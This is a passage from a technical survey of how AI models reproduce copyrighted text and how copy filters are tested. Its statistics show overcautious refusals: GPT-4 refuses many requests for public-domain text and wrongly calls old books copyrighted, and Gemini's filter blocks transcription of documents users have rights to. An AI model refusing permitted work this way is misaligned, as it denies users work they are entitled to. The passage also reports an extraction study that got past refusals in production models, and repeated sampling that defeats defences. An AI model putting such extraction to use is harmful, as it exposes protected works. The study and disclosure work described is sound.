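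Subtracting the two rates gives 0.4%, but the researchers counted function by function and found that the model reproduced 0.5% only after the extra training. The figures differ because the earlier version reproduced a few functions that the later one did not. Counting individual passages is better because it also shows the operator which passages to protect.

The stand-in is imperfect because the later version was also trained on much besides the tested functions, so it may just be better at programming. The earlier version may also have been trained on copies of the same code. An operator without an earlier version can use passages written after the training data ends, or a model trained only on openly licensed text, as the copying-reduction score in *Anchored Decoding* does.

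### Scoring the typical answer and the worst one

CoTaEval gives the model the opening of a protected text and compares its continuation with the real one on eight metrics. Two measure exact copying by the length of the longest match, one in characters and the other in words. Five measure near-copying: two ROUGE scores, the total length of all shared runs of more than three words, the overlap in three-word sequences, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The eighth compares meaning by the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings.

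None of the defences did well on the eighth measure, similarity in meaning, when the model had memorised the articles. This result is hard to interpret for news. Wei and colleagues want defences to preserve the facts, but an accurate account of an event has to resemble the article in meaning, so the measure can't distinguish a disguised copy from a correct answer.

A win rate summarises eight measures on 1,000 articles. It is the probability that, on one measure and one article, a method's answer is less similar to the original than the answer of another method drawn at random. A win rate ranks methods but doesn't show how much copying remains, and it depends on which methods are compared. On Llama 2 7B with news articles in the prompt, MemFree set to block six-token runs had a win rate of 45.7% against the other kinds of defence. With the same settings, it had a win rate of 63.0% against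 two weaker versions of itself and the undefended model.

Chen and colleagues found that most continuations of novels had low ROUGE-L scores and a few had very high ones, so they report the share above 0.8 instead of an average. That share depends on the threshold, and it would leave out a fifty-word continuation with eleven words swapped, which scores 0.78. An operator should therefore also report the longest copied passage in the test and read the worst answers. In CoTaEval, both MemFree and the standing instruction lowered average similarity, but some answers remained close to full copies.

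### Copies that share little wording

All but one of CoTaEval's measures compare wording, so a defence can do well on them while the model retells a protected story. Chen and colleagues measured this non-literal copying with 118 copyrighted novels. GPT-4 extracted about twenty main events from a published study guide to each novel, and the researchers also listed the characters. They gave a model the opening of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which of the novel's other events appeared in the result, and a search for names found the characters. The researchers counted a story as copying if it shared more than five events or more than three characters with the novel, ignoring any characters named in the prompt.

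The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B. Fact recall is the score for answering questions about the novels, out of 100.

| Version | Nearly literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Standing instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Model further trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

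MemFree removed almost all the literal copying but had no effect on non-literal copying, such as copied plots, because it only blocks listed word sequences. Its perfect score for fact recall is weak evidence that it preserves accuracy, because the correct answers average 2.6 words and the filter has almost nothing to block.

Further training, which isn't an inference-time defence, reduced all three kinds of copying but also reduced the model's knowledge of the books. The effect varies between models. Mixtral 8x7B copied events 1.3% of the time before such training and 2.0% after.

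Human readers checked a sample of the events that the event check had flagged and found that about a third weren't in the stories. Some of the remaining overlap may come from events that many stories share, such as a wedding or a death in the family. Chen and colleagues had no version of Llama 3 70B trained without the novels to compare against. The low rates of the smallest models, such as 0.2% for events in Llama 2 7B, suggest that chance accounts for little of the 6.9%, but small models also write less coherent stories.

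Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, extend the comparison to style, narrative voice and scene structure, because infringement under EU law doesn't require identical wording. A language model scores each aspect against written criteria, and other criteria cover permitted uses such as parody and quotation. Scharrenberg and Sun tested Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on translations of historical Dutch literature. The instruction-following versions showed some similarity in style before they were trained on these books, so a raw score again has to be compared with a reference score. Unlearning reduced the similarity but left detectable traces. They say legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

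A similarity score cannot settle whether a developer is liable for copyright infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that developers should use benchmark results to decide what to fix rather than to determine liability, which also depends on access to the work and on defences such as fair use.

A model can reproduce what a training function does in different code, much as it can retell a plot in new words. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation. They gave models the first line of a training function, with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had an AI coding agent run both the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs. They counted a function as functionally memorised if at least 80% of the results matched, the model's version scored below 0.75 on BLEU against the original, and the reference model's version didn't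 behave the same way.

Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions were memorised by this test. The researchers had chosen functions containing logic that an owner might want to protect. In one case, OLMo 3 32B reproduced a rule with fixed values for particular cities. Its text similarity to the original was only 0.26, but 80% of its outputs matched, and none of the reference model's did. Overall, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that OLMo 3 32B had memorised by this test. It also flagged many functions that shared boilerplate with the original but behaved differently.

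Running the code takes two to five minutes per function. Having a language model read both versions and judge whether they are equivalent is faster. The best model found 68% of the matches with a false-positive rate of 1%. About 2% of the functions in that test were matches, so out of 10,000 functions, the model would find about 134 of 197 matches and wrongly flag about 98 others. It is useful for choosing which functions to run, but too unreliable to block answers by itself.

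### Drawing more than one answer

Many tests use greedy decoding because it gives the same output every time. Real services usually sample, and a passage that greedy decoding misses may still be likely to appear. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token training passage. The correct next token was ranked second most likely, so the model produced a different one and never returned to the original. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

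At that rate, it takes six attempts on average to extract the passage, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success. The operator can calculate such a probability without drawing samples. One run of the model over the prompt and the passage gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the passage. This also works for defences that change the probabilities at each step, such as blending two models, if the operator uses the altered probabilities. It doesn't work for systems that rewrite finished answers, so the operator has to test those by sampling. The calculation also misses near-copies, because it covers only the exact passage.

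Testing only the most likely answer can change which defence looks best. Hakimi and colleagues compared activation steering, which acts while the model runs, with two methods that edit the model's weights, their own and an older one called REVS. For each of the 634 passages that OLMo 7B recites, they drew 21 answers: one greedy, fifteen sampled at three settings, and five from beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel. They counted a passage as recovered if any answer had a BLEU score of at least 0.75.

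| Method | Recovered in the greedy answer | Recovered in any of 21 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their weight editing, up to five updates | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| REVS | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Activation steering | 13.9% | 28.4% |

REVS did best of the three methods on the greedy test but worst on the longer one. When the researchers drew 76 answers for each of 100 passages, recovery rose from 25% to 29% for their own method and from 28% to 42% for REVS. Steering also made the model repeat itself more often. Its result may slightly overstate how well it works, because the steering direction was calculated from 240 of the passages used in the test.

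These rates were measured on passages chosen because the model recites them, so ordinary users would see far fewer leaks. They show how much protection remains when someone prompts the model repeatedly.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn repeated sampling into a score, the average of the highest leakage found in k answers to the same question. If the operator draws n answers and c of them leak, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one leak is

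1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 200 answers, two of which leak, a user who asks 20 times has a 19% chance of seeing a leak. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing one batch of 20.

A reference model also scores higher with more attempts, because it gets more guesses. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model trained on these authors answered correctly 28.8% of the time with one attempt, and at least once in 128 attempts 88.6% of the time. The reference model, which had never seen them, scored 16.9% and 62.2%. After unlearning with a method called LoUK, the model scored 4.9% with one attempt, well below the reference model, and 60.2% with 128, about the same as the reference model. Comparing LoUK's score for 128 attempts with the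 reference model's score for one would make LoUK look like a failure.

Sampling settings also affect leakage. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices across tokens, and top-p limits those choices to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On the TOFU questions, leakage hardly rose with more attempts when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but rose steeply when top-p was 1.0. An operator should test the settings it uses and, if users can change them, the loosest settings they can choose.

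Leakage over a conversation needs to be tested separately. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) measured how many contact details from training emails three models disclosed over ten turns while a search tool added unrelated passages. Keeping the full conversation in the model's input led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it after every turn. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of the matches were already in the model's input, so counting them would have overstated memorisation.

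Even a long test with no leaks leaves some doubt. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 leaks, the operator would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak.

### Measuring quality where the defence acts

Wei and colleagues test the model's general ability and what it still knows about the news articles and books. For general ability, they use MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten. For news, they ask factual questions about the protected articles and others from the same collection, and score the answers by word-overlap F1. For the protected books, they ask the model to summarise a chapter.

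In the speed test, every method must write exactly 200 tokens, because a defence that often refuses would otherwise look fast. The table shows the results for the model that memorised the news articles.

| Method | Win rate against copying | MMLU | MT-Bench | F1, protected articles | F1, other articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
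| Standing instruction | 54.1% | 34.0 | 4.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
| Random noise in the model's scores | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 27.9 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 33.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

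Much of the damage didn't show up on general tests. The standing instruction barely changed the MMLU score but lowered scores on news questions by about seven points, including on questions about articles that nobody had asked to protect. The best unlearning method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. It lowered the score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, by only two points but halved the score on open-ended tasks. Two other unlearning methods had win rates above 60% and more than halved both general scores. Finding good settings took about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each method, and the search must be repeated whenever somebody asks for more text to be removed.

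When the protected articles were in the prompt, the ranking of the defences depended on the model. The standing instruction had a higher win rate than MemFree on Llama 2 7B (59.1% against 45.7%) but a much lower one on Llama 2 70B (28.4% against 62.8%). On Gemma 2 9B, which Google hadn't trained to treat such instructions separately from the user's text, the instruction did hardly better than no defence.

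Results also depend on a method's settings. In the same test on Llama 2 7B, MemFree's F1 on the protected articles was 47.3 when it blocked six-token runs, 53.5 at twelve and 53.9 at 24, which equals the score without a defence. Protection weakened as the blocked runs got longer. CoTaEval's main results show only one setting per method, which for MemFree and R-CAD was the one that reduced copying most. The comparison in *Anchored Decoding* is fairer, because it covers several settings and quality is judged only among those that met the copying target.

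The R-CAD row is the most misleading, because the defence seldom acted on the test questions but badly damaged the answers when it did. The quality tests of the medical vector database and of BloomScrub share this flaw to some degree. An operator therefore needs a third quality score covering only the answers the defence changed.

An overall average can hide a lot, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% involve protected text. Its guard detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

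| Prompts | Flagged, answer replaced | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 touching protected text | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The guard catches 900 prompts, misses 100 and replaces 9,990 harmless answers, so only about one replacement in twelve is justified. If the replaced answers are 20 points less accurate than the originals, the service's average accuracy falls by about 0.2 points. No ordinary benchmark would detect that drop, even though nearly 10,000 people would have received a noticeably worse answer for no benefit. The margin of error on the MMLU scores above is around three points, and a test of 1,000 typical prompts would contain only about eleven replaced answers.

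Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would avoid about 9,000 unnecessary replacements, and nearly half of the remaining replacements would be justified. Raising detection from 90% to 99% instead would catch 90 more protected prompts. The better choice depends on how harmful a leak would be, since preventing the leak of a medical record may justify many clumsy answers, but preventing the leak of a paragraph from a novel probably doesn't.

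To measure the loss of accuracy, the operator can run the guard over 100,000 harmless prompts and keep the thousand or so that it flags. If the guard is a prompt filter, this step doesn't require running the chat model. The model then answers each flagged prompt with and without the defence, and a grader compares both answers with the correct one, because grading against the undefended answer would penalise a good rewrite. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately also helps, because a user can see a refusal but may act on a wrong answer. A thousand pairs are enough to show a 20-point loss clearly.

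If a model samples its words, the runs with and without the defence should use the same random draws. Answers the defence doesn't change will then be identical, so any difference is due to the defence. This would have shown how many of the medical chatbot's answers were substitutes.

Harmless prompts from general benchmarks are too easy a test for false positives, because few come near the protected text. False positives will mostly affect people who ask about related subjects, and may affect them every time they use the service. A test for a guard on novels should include questions about their plots, requests for reviews and short quotations, and stories in the same genre. A test for a guard on medical records should include prompts about patients who have the same illness as somebody on the protected list but a different age or medicines.

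## Filters in deployed products

Companies that run popular AI products publish some of the rules their copying filters follow, but hardly any test results. The rules differ mainly in how long a match must be to trigger the filter and what then happens to the answer.

### What the filters look for

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Since June 2022, customers have been able to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. It ignores spaces, but Ippolito and colleagues found that code with renamed variables got past it. The index leaves out code hosted elsewhere, and it also lacks the newest code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months.

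If the customer blocks matches, Copilot hides matching suggestions from the programmer. If the customer allows them, Copilot links to the files containing the same code and names any licence it finds. For suggestions that appear during typing, it does this only after the programmer accepts one, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

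Copilot's coding agent, which works in the background without supervision, can't block matches. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), customers who have chosen to block matches get a highlighted passage in the agent's log instead. A reviewer who doesn't open the log won't know that the code matches someone else's. The setting also affects who pays if the owner sues, because GitHub promised to indemnify customers who used the blocking filter. It later extended the promise to some uses of the linked references.

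Google's Gemini stops generating when its output too closely resembles existing text, and developers who call it through the API receive the code RECITATION as the reason. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data" and gives no length or similarity threshold. According to Google Cloud, a blocked response omits the field that would hold the text. Google advises developers to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature. A higher temperature makes a model more likely to depart from a memorised passage, but also more likely to produce wrong words, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs an exact transcript.

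Google's business products also cite sources. Google Cloud says that when Gemini quotes a web page at length, the product cites the page, and that citations for code may include the licence. Programmers can change a setting to block code that matches a cited source.

Microsoft sells its filter as a separate service, which developers can run on the output of a language model. It flags matches, and the developer decides whether to block or revise the answer. Microsoft publishes the most detailed thresholds of any of these companies:

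| Material | What the service flags |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words |
| News articles | More than 200 characters, exact or substantially similar |
| Pages from webmd.com, a health site | More than 200 characters |
| Recipes | 40 or more characters of stories, inventive names or creative description |

Microsoft's service allows plain lists of ingredients and short, factual summaries of news articles that cite their source. The table doesn't list novels, although one of Microsoft's example customers uses the service to catch excerpts from books. A separate check covers code from GitHub, but its index ends on 6 April 2023, so it can't recognise code published there later.

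OpenAI and Anthropic have said less about their filters. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* included chunks of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. In January 2024, OpenAI called the recitation of training text a rare bug and said it had measures to prevent this. It also said the *Times* might have manipulated its prompts and picked the worst of many attempts, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic has told a court that it always had guardrails against reciting lyrics and that any failure was a bug, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Neither company explained in these statements what it compares answers with or how long a match has to be. In outside tests, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues found that both companies train their models to refuse requests for news articles and also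 filter the output.

None of the five companies gives an error rate in these documents and statements. GitHub's figure of less than 1% is the share of suggestions that match. It doesn't measure how many copies the filter misses or how many of the matches are boilerplate.

### How much book text production models gave out

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured what got past these safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover 13 well-known books, 11 of them still in copyright in the US, from four commercial models through the companies' developer interfaces. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, and divided the total number of words by the length of the book. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

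| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain novels. It refused at first, but then almost never refused to continue. GPT-4.1 was much harder to start and stopped at the end of the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied from the beginning.

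These were the worst cases. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and one of the 13 books wasn't extracted from any model. Neither was a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, so the long matches weren't lucky guesses. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report their most successful run, so the table doesn't rank the models by overall risk. It does show that refusing the first request and refusing to continue are separate abilities.

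These results probably arose because the filters didn't cover the first Harry Potter novel or because they checked each reply separately. A shortage of storage or computing power can't explain them. The novel is roughly 100,000 tokens long, and a Bloom filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could hold all its ten-token runs in about 180 kilobytes. The text came out over dozens or hundreds of replies, and a filter that checks only the current reply can't detect that a user has collected most of a novel. An operator could keep a running total of how much of each protected work a user has received.

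The researchers told all four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the researchers don't say their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

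### Ordinary requests that the safeguards stop

The best comparison of correct and mistaken refusals is already old. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) asked seven chat models for long quotations from 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain. They counted only matches of more than 160 characters, a threshold taken from a German law on user-generated content. They labelled at least 260 answers by hand for each model and each group of books. A perfectly selective model would refuse every request for text from the copyrighted books and none for text from the public-domain books.

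| Model | Characters copied per copyrighted book | Characters copied per public-domain book | Answers that copied protected text | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 | 33,034 | 7% | 18–19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 2,716 | 1% | 35–91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 697 | 1,899 | 9% | 10–12% |

GPT-4 was the most useful of the three. It reproduced about 43 times as much text from the public-domain books as from the protected ones, while Llama 2 reproduced less than three times as much. Still, GPT-4 refused nearly one in five requests for public-domain text. It sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book and then claimed that the book was under copyright. GPT-3.5 leaked least and refused most. Its range is probably so wide because many of its refusals gave no copyright reason.

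The researchers attribute most of these refusals to training rather than to a filter. But they also saw GPT-4 begin a copyrighted passage and stop after a few words, which looks like the work of an output filter. These interruptions were common in the June 2023 version and rare in the November one.

The evidence for Gemini consists of complaints on developer forums. In *finishReason*, a developer named Daniel describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and police reports that its users upload. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly cut off the assistant's answers. In one case, given a prompt of about 256,000 tokens, it stopped after 347 tokens. It returned a message that the text might resemble existing copyrighted works, but the user saw a generic error.

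Other developers have had the same trouble with text they were entitled to copy. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a company wanted Gemini to transcribe documents to which the company held the rights, but Gemini found some of the text on the open web and stopped. Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, processed 3,000 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website in a day without a problem. The next day, many of them failed with the same prompt, and Gemini cited a patent application as the source. Another user triggered the filter by requesting a short function that connects to a test database, according to *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*.

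Forum posts can't show how common such failures are, because people whose requests succeed have no reason to post. Google could prevent most of the reported failures by exempting text that already appears in the prompt. This would help with transcription, summaries and code editing, but not with the database function, where the filter probably matched boilerplate.

Filters that react to a person's name fail more visibly. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names had the same effect, and some belonged to people who had complained about false statements ChatGPT had made about them. Such a block also stops answers about everyone else with that name, and can interrupt a summary of a document that mentions one of them in passing. Blocking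 the name only when it appears next to the disputed fact would avoid most of these failures.

### What courts have made of filters

A filter can help a company defend a copyright case by stopping copied text from reaching users. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, that training on copyrighted books was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. Claims over pirated copies of the books proceeded towards trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Alsup's order noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any such text had reached users, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if it had.

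The filter counted in Anthropic's favour, but only because nobody disputed that it worked. BakerHostetler notes that the parties settled soon afterwards and that the settlement left claims over outputs open. Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same month as the Anthropic ruling. Tests in that case had drawn no more than about fifty words of the authors' books from Meta's models. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors brought compelling evidence of copied output, but their own results suggest that writers whose books are heavily memorised could now produce some.

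*Concord v. Anthropic* shows how a filter can count against the company that uses it. Music publishers are suing over the lyrics of 499 songs. Early on, they asked for an order against further use of the lyrics, and in January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails and apply them to new models. The remaining question was training. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics, without deciding whether that training was fair use (Brittain, 2025).

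The guardrails came up again when Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim that it was liable for copying by its users. Such a claim typically depends on what the company knew. The publishers argued that Anthropic had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers while improving its guardrails, and so knew that users were getting lyrics. Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025, writing that on these allegations Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so this was not a finding of fact. But the ruling gives companies a reason to be wary of the records that good testing produces, which may be part of why they publish no error rates.

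The court may never rule on that argument, because Anthropic says the publishers have since dropped their claims over users' copying. The remaining question is whether Anthropic itself infringed, and both sides have asked Lee to decide much of the case without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude makes the copy, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed answers, and that it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The publishers describe the guardrails as an afterthought. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics precisely so that Claude could supply them on request.

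The publishers also object to new lyrics that Claude writes, which they say compete with their songs. A filter that blocks copied text can't prevent this, because the new lyrics don't match any existing text. American judges disagree about whether competition from new AI text counts as harm. Alsup rejected the idea, while the judge in the Meta case accepted it in principle but found that the authors hadn't proved it, as Fenwick explains. At a hearing in October 2026, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the claims in November but let the publishers try again, according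 to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Filters also do not address the claim that the model itself is a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the decision as finding that both the lyrics in the answers and their memorisation inside the model can be infringing copies. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers, and simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics. OpenAI appealed. If the ruling stands, a company could block every copied line and still infringe in Germany by keeping a model that has memorised the songs.

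The American rulings don't settle this point. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the books and still found the training fair use, but his case involved no answers that copied the books. A judge in a case that did might weigh the copy inside the model differently.

The question matters less when a product fetches a text instead of remembering it. PPC Land reports that CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works, and that the complaint describes a browser assistant reproducing part of a paywalled article. A filter that compares each answer with the page the product has just fetched would catch such copying. It would need no list of protected texts, since the original is already in the prompt. But it would have to distinguish a publisher's article from a user's own document, such as a lease, which Gemini's filter fails to do, according to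 the developers' complaints.
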